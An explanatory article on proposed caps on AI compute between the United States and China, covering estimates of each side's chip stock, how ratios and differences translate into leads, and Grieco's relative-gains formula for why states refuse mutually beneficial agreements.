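# Relative-gains concerns and unequal AI compute caps between the United States and China

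## What a compute cap limits and how much compute each side has

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the processing capacity, or compute, that states use for artificial intelligence. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. American firms own most of the world's stock and Chinese firms own a small part of it, so almost any cap between the United States and China would either lock in that gap or change it. International relations scholars say a state has a relative-gains concern when it judges an agreement by how its position changes compared with its rival's, and not only by whether the agreement leaves it better off. Because of this concern, either country could reject a cap that would make both safer.

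### What the chips do

A developer first uses chips to train a model. Over weeks or months, the chips run vast amounts of text or other data through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The size of a training run is measured by the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, 3.5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3 in 2025, and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. The total depends on the number of chips and how long they run. A hundred thousand H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days if each worked at 40 percent of its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

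Researchers also need chips for experiments, such as testing new network designs and doing small trial runs to predict how a large one will behave. Once a model is ready, developers need chips to run it for users, which is called inference. Every answer requires some computation, so this need continues for as long as people use the model.

Since countries own many kinds of chip, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing power. Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, estimates that China's AI industry uses about 237,000 H100e running at all times to serve every use he could list, from chatbots to video surveillance, and a dedicated pool of about 128,000 for training. By his estimate, some 300 million people who occasionally ask short questions use only about 1,000 H100e, compared with roughly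 50,000 for business customers inside China. Epoch AI has found that most AI compute worldwide probably goes to users other than the leading AI laboratories. A limit on a country's whole stock would therefore apply to compute for shopping sites and traffic cameras as well as for the next large model.

Chips appeal to arms controllers because people can count them. A few companies design most of the advanced ones, so Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), could estimate who owns the world's stock from the sales of five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), company accounts and studies of large data centres. Better training methods are harder to track because they can cross a border in a published paper or with an engineer who changes jobs. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that most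 advances in either country soon spread to the other or are stolen by it.

### Four kinds of cap

A *training ceiling* limits every training run to the same number of FLOP in both states, but does not limit how many chips either state has. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a limit of this kind and points out that it would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving what a run of fixed size can produce.

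The other three limit the stock of chips. A *proportional freeze* holds both states' stocks at their present ratio, so a leader with ten times as many chips as the follower keeps that ten-to-one ratio. A *narrowing cap* stops the leader's stock from growing and lets the follower's rise to a set level below it, for instance from a tenth of the leader's stock to half. An *equal ceiling* sets the same maximum stock for both states, whether or not the follower can reach it.

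The same compute cap can constrain one country much more than the other. A training ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would have prohibited the American models GPT-4 and Grok 3 but allowed China's DeepSeek-V3.

### How much compute each side has

The most quoted recent ratio comes from *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), by Phillips-Robins and Tan, two fellows of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, measured as each country's stock of AI processors weighted by how effective each one is. They do not show how they calculated the range, and they acknowledge that China's total is hard to establish because it depends on estimates of the chips already installed, the output of Chinese factories, legal imports, smuggling and how long chips last. For factory output alone, the Trump administration thought that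 Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

Corvino's colleague Aqib Zakaria tried to count the chips directly. His companion ChinaTalk article adds up everything that Chinese users own or can reach:

| Where the chips come from | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
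| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Smuggling alone creates a great deal of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations to estimate how much compute was smuggled into China through 2025, giving a median of 660,000 H100e and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute inside China would have been smuggled.

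Corvino's estimate from demand also came to 2.8 million, and the two men had not discussed their estimates beforehand. The match provides less support than it appears to, because his total depends on how heavily China's chips are used. His workloads require a minimum of about 558,000 H100e, and he assumed that only 20 percent of chips are working at any moment. The same workloads would imply 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an official ministry utilisation rate of 71.4 percent for all computing facilities nationwide. That rate would bring his total below 800,000, but it isn't specific to AI facilities and may well measure something other than the share of AI chips in use.

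For the American side, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Zakaria takes the world total, also from Epoch, to be 20 million H100e, which gives those five firms about 14 million. The ratio then depends on what counts as Chinese:

- Epoch's own count of Chinese owners leaves out smuggled and rented chips and comes to just over 5 percent of the world total, so the American lead is about 14 to 1.
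- Zakaria's count of chips inside China, smuggled ones included, is about 1.8 million, and the lead is about 8 to 1.
- With rented chips added it falls to about 5 to 1, and some machines now appear on both sides, because American cloud companies own part of what Chinese firms rent.

All three ratios understate the American stock somewhat because they omit every owner outside the big five. xAI alone had roughly as much compute at the end of 2025 as Epoch's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China. The Carnegie range of 9 to 12 is consistent enough with this evidence to use "about ten to one" as a working figure, if it counts only chips owned or held at home. Negotiators who also counted rented chips would start from a different ratio.

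Measuring compute in H100e can also distort the comparison. The conversion divides a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by the H100's, and Epoch AI warns that the result is approximate and most accurate for training. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with slow arithmetic to satisfy American export controls and unusually large memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Zakaria's table lists as only 224,000 H100e, although an H20 may serve users better than an H100 does. A total in H100e can also overstate China's capacity to train large models. In ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Corvino disputes the argument by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. Corvino argues that a single total hides differences in quality. Training draws on China's best chips, so the country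 may have plenty of compute for serving users and too little for training its next large model.

### Why China's official figures look so different

Chinese authorities report "intelligent computing capacity" in EFLOPS, a unit of speed equal to 10¹⁸ operations a second. (FLOP, without the S, counts operations regardless of speed.) The National Data Administration reported 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and Xinhua reported 2,185 for the end of June 2026. The newest figure, from a computing conference in Hunan province, is 2,592 for the end of September, according to the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa in *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

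The 1,882 exaflops that the ministry announced in April 2026 can mislead. The Star reported talk of a "dark pool" of compute in *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), since the total was more than 6,000 times China's capacity on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The newspaper acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable. Top500 ranks individual supercomputers, while the ministry's figure is a national total.

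Converting the official Chinese figure into H100s clears up much of the confusion. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official count for June 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at that precision, so the count equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria finds inside China. The agreement may be partly luck, because the conversion assumes that officials used 16-bit ratings throughout, and rated speeds are manufacturers' specifications that Chinese chips may not reach in use. Official language is also loose. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026) describes "computing power" as the capacity to process information, send it through networks and store it. A 2022 Chinese white paper, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 19.6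 million general-purpose servers alongside 500,000 AI servers.

Claims about shares of the world total are harder to reconcile. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, that gives China 39 percent of global intelligent computing capacity and the United States 31 percent. But the National Data Administration ranks China second. If China's 1,590 EFLOPS were 39 percent of the world total, the whole world would have about 4 million H100e, fewer than the 5 million that Epoch AI attributes to Google alone. The institute's percentages are older than the 1,590 figure, but a difference of a year or so is too short to explain the discrepancy. The two sides roughly agree on how many chips China has but disagree on how many the rest of the world has.

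### The gap between the best models

Having ten times the hardware has not given the United States a comparable lead in what its models can do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models, and every leading model on it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have followed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, in a comparison that covers releases through December 2025. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone may download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this comparison does not separate countries.

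Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of one to two years. The seven-month lead on the index is well short of that, probably in part because methods spread from one country to the other and because a large share of American chips do something other than train leading models. The index also compares only each country's best model. It doesn't measure how many copies a country can run, which is what a larger stock of chips most directly increases.

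### A cap that helps both and that one refuses

As of early October 2026, the United States and China do not appear to be negotiating any cap on compute. The idea comes from researchers, and Finke treats an agreement between NATO members and China as a hypothetical case. Official policy so far is one-sided, with American export rules limiting what China may buy. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules under which Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s, a more capable successor to the H100, as American customers do. Phillips-Robins and Tan consider that too generous and would aim for a lead of 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants sales to stop whenever the lead drops below 10 to 1. These measures need no Chinese consent and put no limit on American stocks, but they show that people in Washington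 already think about compute as a ratio.

Suppose both governments put the chance of an AI disaster that neither could control at one in ten if they keep racing, and at one in fifty under a cap that narrows the American lead. (These odds are invented.) The cap would freeze the American stock of compute and let China's grow from a tenth of that stock to half of it. Each country would be far safer than without the agreement. American officials still refuse, because their lead would shrink from tenfold to twofold and they worry about what China might do with its relative gain.

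## How to tell who gains relative to whom

A cap can shrink a country's lead by one measure and widen it by another. Suppose the United States holds 100 units of compute and China holds 10, with each unit equal to roughly 150,000 H100e based on the estimates above. If a cap lets these stocks rise to 200 and 40, the American lead falls from 10:1 to 5:1 as a ratio but grows from 90 to 160 units as a difference. Whether the United States has lost ground depends on what the chips are for and what would have happened without the cap.

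### When the ratio matters and when the difference does

The ratio of American to Chinese compute matters most for the quality of the best model each country can train. Quality rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling adds about the same improvement, whether from 10 units to 20 or from 100 to 200. If quality equals *a* + *b* ln *C*, where *C* is compute and *a* and *b* are constants, then the American lead in quality before the cap, with 100 units against China's 10, is *b* ln(100/10), or 2.30*b*. After the cap, with 200 units against 40, it is *b* ln(200/40), or 1.61*b*. The lead in quality shrinks by 30 percent, although the difference in compute grows from 90 units to 160.

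This calculation assumes that both countries train models equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates models' capabilities to their training FLOP and the quality of their algorithms, which improves over time. Better algorithms could therefore make up for part of a compute gap.

The difference in compute matters when the benefit depends on how many AI systems a country can run at once. If one unit runs 100,000 copies of a model (an invented figure), the United States could run 9 million more copies than China before the cap and 16 million more after it. If each extra copy does extra work, such as testing a drug design or searching software for flaws, the American advantage has grown. The difference also matters for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and the example adds about 10 million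 H100e to the American lead.

The right measure is less obvious when the two countries' systems work against each other, for instance by attacking and defending the same networks. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two formulas for a contest between sides with resources C₁ and C₂ and chances of winning p₁ and p₂. The ratio formula is p₁/p₂ = (C₁/C₂)ᵐ, and the difference formula is p₁ = 1/(1 + exp[s(C₂ − C₁)]). The parameters *m* and *s* set how strongly an advantage in resources affects the chances of winning.

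The choice of formula reverses the result in the example. Under the ratio formula with *m* = 1, the cap lowers the American chance of winning from 91 percent to 83 percent. Under the difference formula with *s* = 0.02, one of the values that Hirshleifer plots, the same cap raises it from 86 percent to 96 percent. Doubling both stocks would leave the odds unchanged under the ratio formula, as *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) explains, but would help the larger side under the difference formula. If *m* is very large, the larger side almost always wins, so a fall in the American advantage from 10:1 to 5:1 barely lowers its chance of winning.

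Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit battles on uniform ground where both sides have full information, and the difference formula to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. Rivalry between AI systems in guarded data centres seems closer to the second kind, but he had armies, lawsuits and election campaigns in mind, and his paper is theoretical and gives no evidence about compute.

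### Turning a ratio into a time lag

A compute ratio can also be stated as a time lag. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor *g* each year, a country with one *R*th of the leader's compute is ln *R* / ln *g* years behind. With fivefold growth, a 10:1 ratio is a lag of ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 years (17 months), and a 5:1 ratio is a lag of one year. The lag does not change much with slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a 10:1 ratio is a lag of 20 months.

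The lag between actual models is much shorter. Epoch AI put the average at seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the gap was only about two months, although the company acknowledges a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

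Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3 percent in October. But a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability if the test is too easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's figure of eight months deserves more weight than the percentages because the agency chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not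 have seen.

The observed lag is about half the calculated one partly because most chips probably do other work, so a country's chip stock is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI's rough estimates of training compute for two models released in 2025 are 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. That 4.4-to-1 ratio converts to a lag of 11 months. Comparing training runs also has limits, because xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times as much as GPT-5, but scored lower on Epoch's index.

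The rest of the explanation is probably that Chinese developers draw on American work. They borrow methods, rent chips and, according to American companies, train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, reports that stricter rules on chip rental and better defences against distillation could lengthen the lag to nine months. A compute cap would not close these routes, so one that preserved a 17-month lead in chips might still leave the United States with a seven-month lead in models.

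A lag also does not tell a government how long it could safely pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. In his scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. At the start, it gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The six and 12 months are assumptions borrowed from another group's scenario, and the 81 percent is derived from them. None of these figures is a measurement of China.

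The calendar lag becomes misleading once a cap stops growth. After a two-year freeze with the United States at 100 units and China at 10, it would be almost three and a half years since the United States had only 10 units. The lag would have more than doubled during the freeze, even though neither country's amount of compute had changed.

### Three baselines

A relative gain is a change, so its size depends on the starting point. The simplest baseline is today's ratio. If that is 10:1, the cap in the example halves the US advantage. But when chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are included, the US lead was already about 5 to 1. A negotiator who accepted that count would conclude that a cap at 200 and 40 leaves the ratio unchanged. Smuggling makes the baseline even harder to agree on. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would be roughly a third of China's total, according to its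 *Geopolitics of AI*, and Beijing might not want to declare that compute.

Governments may instead compare a cap with the ratio they expect without one. The American rule that lets Chinese customers buy half as many H200s as Americans do could allow up to 2 million sales, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, which would roughly double the compute inside China. Suppose a similar rule covered every kind of chip and China made none of its own. If the United States added 100 units, China would add 50, and their stocks would grow from 100 and 10 to 200 and 60. Compared with that outcome, a cap of 200 units for the United States and 40 for China is a relative gain for the United States. But if stricter export controls would have held China at 10 units while the American stock doubled, the same cap is a large relative gain for China, because the American lead would be 5:1 instead of 20:1.

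The expected gap between models can differ from the gap in chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that Americans who want to slow AI development should ask how large the gap would be if the United States did slow down. Their answer depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from American models and chips. If most of it comes from American models and chips, a US slowdown would also slow China.

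The remaining baseline is an uncontrolled race, which could end in a catastrophe for both countries or in victory for one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a fictional case in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the United States will use it to develop AI far beyond human level, and threatens war. The two governments agree to limits that fall mostly on American development. Compared with its position just before the agreement, the United States loses heavily relative to China, but its government accepts because the alternative might be nuclear war.

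The chance of catastrophe can change which country gains relative to the other. In the example, the American lead in model quality is 2.30 without the cap and 1.61 with it. Suppose that no lead remains after a catastrophe and that an unrestrained race has a 75 percent chance of ending in one, as Gan's scenario assumes. The expected American lead without the cap is then 2.30 × 0.25, or about 0.58. The expected lead with the cap would be larger if the chance of catastrophe under it were below 64 percent. With the lower odds from the earlier example, one in ten without a cap and one in fifty with it, the cap reduces the expected lead from 2.07 to 1.58, and the United States loses relative to China.

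By this arithmetic, whenever a lower risk of catastrophe raises the expected American lead, China is relatively worse off, even though it is also more likely to survive. No sane government would refuse a lower risk on that ground. A comparison against this baseline therefore has to include the absolute gain from avoiding disaster, which a purely relative measure leaves out.

### The four caps in numbers

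All the caps in this table start from stocks of 100 and 10. Each lag is the ratio of the stocks expressed as time, assuming fivefold growth a year.

| Cap | US and Chinese stocks | Ratio | Difference | Lag in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional freeze | 100 and 10 | 10:1 | 90 | 17 months |
| Narrowing cap | 100 and 30 | 3.3:1 | 70 | 9 months |
| Equal ceiling, once China reaches it | 100 and 100 | 1:1 | 0 | None |
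| Training ceiling, if free stocks grow to 200 and 40 | 200 and 40 | 5:1 | 160 | 12 months in stocks, none in the largest permitted run |

The proportional freeze gives neither country a relative gain compared with today, but only if growth stops. A version that let both stocks double, to 200 and 20, would keep the ratio at 10:1 and widen the difference to 180 units, so China would lose ground as measured by the difference but not by the ratio.

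Under the narrowing cap, the United States loses relative to China by every measure in the table. The ratio and the difference both fall because the American stock stays constant while China's grows. The ratio can fall while the difference grows only if the leader's stock also rises. The choice of baseline still matters. If the stocks would have reached 200 and 60 without the cap, the ratio would be 3.3:1 with or without it.

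An equal ceiling would allow China to close the whole American compute lead, but China would first have to obtain 90 more units, which would take 20 months at fourfold growth a year. If export controls kept China near 10 units, the equal ceiling would have the same effect as a freeze for as long as the controls held. Once China reached the ceiling, any remaining American lead in models could disappear quickly. In Gan's scenario, giving the follower as much compute as the leader cuts the time it needs to catch up with a leader that has halted from 12 months to 4.4.

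The measures diverge most under the training ceiling. If each country has enough compute for the largest permitted run, the United States can no longer get a better model by making its runs bigger. It can still do more experiments and run more copies of the finished model, and its surplus for those purposes grows from 90 units to 160. American officials worried about model quality and Chinese officials worried about the number of systems would each see a relative loss for their own country.

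### When both sides have lost

Both governments can honestly complain about stocks of 200 and 40. Washington can point out that its lead has fallen from 10:1 to 5:1, or from 17 months to 12. Beijing can point out that it was 90 units behind and is now 160 behind. If it had expected to reach 60 units without the cap, it has also lost when measured by the ratio. A country whose security rests on having the best model has reason to watch the ratio, while one that fears a much larger force of AI systems has reason to watch the difference. How much weight each government gives to its loss is a separate question, which the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed as a formula.

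Agreeing on one measure would help, but officials may not have one in mind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian found that people mixed the gap between models with other things, such as China's electricity supply and pool of engineers, and favoured policies that implied a larger lead was always better.

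Even two governments with fixed and clear measures may find few caps they can both accept. Suppose Washington insists on a ratio of at least 10:1 and Beijing on a difference of no more than 90 units. If *U* is the American stock and *C* the Chinese one, Washington requires *U* ≥ 10*C* and Beijing requires *U* − *C* ≤ 90. Together these mean that 9*C* ≤ 90, so China cannot grow beyond the 10 units it already has. Cutting the stocks to 50 and 5 would satisfy both conditions, since the ratio stays at 10:1 and the difference falls to 45, but China would have to give up half of its chips.

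## The neorealist argument that rivals refuse unequal gains

Neorealists explain what states do mainly by the lack of a government above them, and much less by their leaders or beliefs. Kenneth Waltz founded the school with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco expanded Waltz's remarks on unequal gains into a full argument for why states turn down agreements that would benefit them. Neither man was writing about AI, but their reasoning applies directly to a cap that lets China's stock of chips grow while the American stock stands still.

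### From anarchy to refusal

The argument starts with anarchy, which realists define as the absence of any authority above states. A firm can sue a partner that defrauds it, and a person can call the police about a violent neighbour, but a state has no such authority to turn to. Grieco thought other scholars had noticed only half of the problem. They worried that nobody enforces agreements between states, while he stressed that nobody protects states from attack, according to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his 1990 book.

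The next premise is that intentions can change. A government can count another country's missiles and factories, but it can't know what that country will want in ten years, under a new leader or after a crisis. Grieco warned that today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy, and Washington and Beijing already treat each other as rivals.

A country that profits more from an agreement can also turn that advantage into power, by spending the profit on weapons or using a new technology to improve its army. Waltz imagined two states dividing a gain two to one, and pointed out that the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. An insecure state therefore has to ask who will gain more, even if both are promised a gain.

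Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists", a term he kept in his book *Cooperation among Nations* (reissued in 2018). Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes his definition, which says that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. A defensive state wants to keep its position but doesn't need to widen its lead, so an American government of this kind could accept a proportional freeze. The people in Washington who told Qian that a larger lead was always better want more than a defensive state needs.

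Grieco was arguing against neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, who thought that the main obstacle to cooperation was cheating and that institutions could reduce it. Inspections would not remove the obstacle Grieco described, which is a state's concern that its rival will gain more. Even if inspectors could find every chip in both countries and China stopped at 30 units under the narrowing cap, the American lead would still fall from 10:1 to 3.3:1. Keohane and the bargaining theorist Robert Powell later questioned how often such a loss would stop a state from cooperating.

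Institutionalists and realists also disagree about which agreements will work. Institutionalists expect states to cooperate readily when an industrial agreement also brings military benefits, because the total gains are large. Realists expect states to cooperate less readily in such cases, according to a 2021 summary of Grieco's "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation", because an unequal gain is more threatening. Compute is such a case, since it has both industrial and military value. Grieco also expected additional partners to make cooperation easier, because they make lopsided gains less likely. Duncan Snidal later developed this point mathematically.

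### The formula and the point of refusal

Grieco expressed the argument as a formula for how a state values an agreement:

U = V − k(W − V)

*V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *U* is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for the difference between the two gains. The sensitivity *k* is the weight the state gives to that difference. If *k* were zero, the state would care only about its own gain. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies.

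Consider a narrowing cap that makes an AI disaster less likely, and suppose this safety is worth 4 to each country, in invented units. China also gains 3 because the cap lets it add chips. The cap is then worth 4 to the United States and 7 to China, and for the United States

U = 4 − k(7 − 4) = 4 − 3k.

Since *U* = 4 − 3*k*, the United States accepts the cap when *k* = 1 (*U* = 1) but refuses it when *k* = 2 (*U* = −2), although the cap would make the country safer. It refuses whenever *k* exceeds 4/3, because *U* is then negative.

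The same steps give the general condition. A state refuses when *U* is negative, which means that *V* < *k*(*W* − *V*). If the partner gains more, *W* − *V* is positive, and dividing both sides by it gives

k > V/(W − V).

If the partner gains no more than the state does, the formula gives no reason to refuse a beneficial agreement, however large *k* is.

| US gain (V) | Chinese gain (W) | The United States refuses when k exceeds |
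|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | No value; it always accepts |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 3.33 |

China would accept the cap worth 4 to the United States and 7 to China at any *k*, because its *U* = 7 − *k*(4 − 7), or 7 + 3*k*. If both governments agree on what each gains, at most one of them can refuse a mutually beneficial cap on relative grounds, but both can refuse if they measure the gains differently. Chinese officials who count running AI systems might value the same cap at 3 for China and 6 for the United States, and they would refuse it if their own *k* exceeded 1.

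A small concession from China can make the United States much less likely to refuse. If China gave up something worth 1 and the United States gained 1 from it, China's total gain would be 6 and the United States' would be 5, so the United States would refuse only if *k* exceeded 5. China might, for example, accept a cap below 30 units or give way in a trade dispute. Grieco saw side payments as a remedy, and Knowt mentions his example of the European Monetary System, in which Ireland and Italy received subsidies for joining an arrangement that Germany's currency dominated.

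### Two problems with the formula

Lieshout pointed out that Grieco's formula is more favourable to cooperation than his verbal description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will decline an agreement if it believes that its partners gain more. The United States would therefore reject a gain of 4 for itself and 7 for China, but under the formula it accepts whenever *k* is below 4/3. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 while its partner gains 60. If *k* is 0.7, *U* is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state agrees even though its partner gains more than twice as much. The formula is more useful because the verbal rule would forbid nearly every agreement that two unequal countries could make.

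His other objection is that Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no agreement. A state may resent an ally's larger gain and still join the alliance, because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Suppose both the United States and China expect an uncontrolled race to leave them 6 units worse off than they are today. Refusing the cap is then worth −6 to the United States rather than zero, and it refuses only if 4 − 3*k* is less than −6, so *k* must exceed 3.33. The threshold is the same if both gains are measured from the expected race, which makes them 10 and 13, as in the last row of the table.

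The gap between the two countries is 3 in both cases, but the Americans tolerate it more easily when they think the race is dangerous. Two officials with the same *k* could therefore disagree about a cap. One who expects a disaster would accept it, while one who considers the risk negligible would see almost no shared benefit and refuse at almost any *k*. If Washington refused a cap, that would not by itself show that Americans care a great deal about relative gains, because they might simply not believe the warnings.

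### What makes k larger

Grieco did not estimate *k* for any pair of countries, but he listed conditions that raise it. The first is a history of hostility. Long-standing adversaries worry much more about unequal gains than states in a security community, whose members no longer expect to fight each other. The United States and China are much closer to adversaries, but they trade heavily and have not fought each other since the Korean War, so *k* is presumably lower for them than for countries on the verge of war.

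He also expected *k* to be higher for security than for economic welfare. A compute cap affects both. An American official has little reason to fear the chips behind a Chinese shopping site, but may worry a great deal about those that train China's most capable model. A cap on a country's whole stock of chips covers both uses, while a ceiling on training applies only where *k* is likely to be highest.

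A state in relative decline should be more sensitive to relative gains than a rising one. This condition is hard to apply here because the trend depends on the measure. The United States still leads in chips and models, so it is not obviously declining in AI, but officials who look at China's industry or electricity supply may see decline. Chinese officials have their own reason for concern if export controls keep the American stock of compute growing faster than theirs. The narrowing cap would itself put the United States into relative decline in compute, which could make it more sensitive in later negotiations.

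The remaining conditions concern what a state can do with its gain. *k* rises when a state can easily turn the gain into greater capability in the same field, and also when it can use that capability in other fields. Compute is easy to use in both ways. A country that earns more from trade must spend years taxing the income and spending it before it has a new weapon or laboratory. A data centre that serves customers this week can run AI experiments next week, and much the same chips can be used to design drugs or search software for flaws.

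Most of these conditions point to a high *k* between the United States and China, at least for the chips that could train the most capable models. But the conditions only rank situations, so they cannot show whether *k* is above or below 4/3.

### A test on trade rules

Grieco tested his theory on trade. By the 1970s, governments had lowered many tariffs, and other obstacles to imports, such as product standards and slow licensing, had become more important. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks, from 1973 to 1979, governments agreed on six codes to limit these obstacles. Grieco compared how well the codes worked from 1980 to 1987, with particular attention to the United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union. Because many of the same governments applied all the codes in the same years, general features of their relationship cannot explain why some codes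 worked better than others.

This table gives the results as Knowt reports them, with the subsidies code split into its two parts:

| Rules | How well they worked | How the EC saw its relative gains |
|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation | Well | Satisfied |
| Import licensing | Well | Not stated |
| Duties to offset foreign subsidies | Well | Satisfied |
| Duties on goods sold below their normal price (anti-dumping) | Partly | Satisfied |
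| Technical standards | Partly | Thought the US would gain more |
| Government purchasing | Partly | Thought the US would gain more |
| Limits on subsidies | Badly | Thought the US would gain more |

Grieco's best evidence is the code on government purchasing. The EC gained from the code because its firms could compete for foreign government contracts, but it resisted extending the code to state-owned companies. Europe had more of these companies than the United States, so the extension would have opened more European contracts to Americans than American contracts to Europeans. The EC gave up further gains to keep the United States from making larger ones.

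Grieco also checked the conditions under which institutionalists expect cooperation. They expect frequent meetings to help, but the committees on subsidies and government purchasing met most often and had some of the poorest results. They also expect small groups to cooperate more easily, but the purchasing code had the fewest members and only partly succeeded. The comparison of meetings is less convincing than it looks, since committees may have met often because their members were already quarrelling.

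A dispute over the anti-dumping code closely resembles one over a compute cap. The United States and the EC already used a particular system for setting anti-dumping duties, and a proposed agreement would have let them keep it while preventing other countries from creating one. Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked the proposal, preferring weak rules for everyone. A proportional freeze on compute would similarly let the United States keep an advantage that China could no longer acquire.

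The United States and most EC members were military allies facing the Soviet Union, and the subject was trade, so by Grieco's account *k* should have been low. If unequal gains caused trouble even in that case, they should cause more between rivals in a field that affects security.

The test still has serious limits. It covers only six codes, and Grieco had to infer what European officials thought about relative gains from how they argued and behaved. Officials who want to protect a domestic industry may complain about unfairness because it sounds better than protectionism. The failure of the subsidy limits is also weak evidence, because the EC expected them to hurt its farmers and its foreign earnings. A government that cared only about absolute gains would also have resisted a net loss. The study also examines how governments carried out existing codes, not whether they would refuse a whole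 agreement, and it doesn't estimate *k*.

### What chip exports reveal about k

Chip sales offer more direct evidence, because both governments have had to decide whether to allow a trade that would benefit the other. The United States began restricting advanced AI chips in 2022 to limit China's development and military use of AI, and American firms lost sales as a result. In a hypothetical sale that would bring the United States 1 unit of profit and give China computing worth 3, a US government that bans the sale must have a *k* above 1/(3 − 1), or 0.5. In general, refusing a trade sets a minimum for *k*, and approving one sets a maximum.

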